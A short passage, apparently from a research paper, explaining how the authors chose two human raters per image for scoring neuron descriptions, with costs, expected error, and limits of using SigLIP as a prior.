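To choose the number of raters, the researchers collected nine labels on each of 300 images and repeatedly drew smaller samples from this data. At most budgets, two raters per image gave the most accurate correlations when every image started with the same probability, and one rater was best when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities. For the main study, they used two raters on each of 90 images, which cost $0.72 per description. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 16% without SigLIP and 12% with it.

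The result fits the correction for test scores, since knowing the error rate can replace some extra votes. But it comes from only five neurons, all with clear concepts, so ambiguity played little part. SigLIP's own mistakes can also affect the estimates. The method that produced the best descriptions in the main study had used SigLIP. It ranked first whether or not SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, but for one of the two networks its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.03 to 0.05 when SigLIP did.
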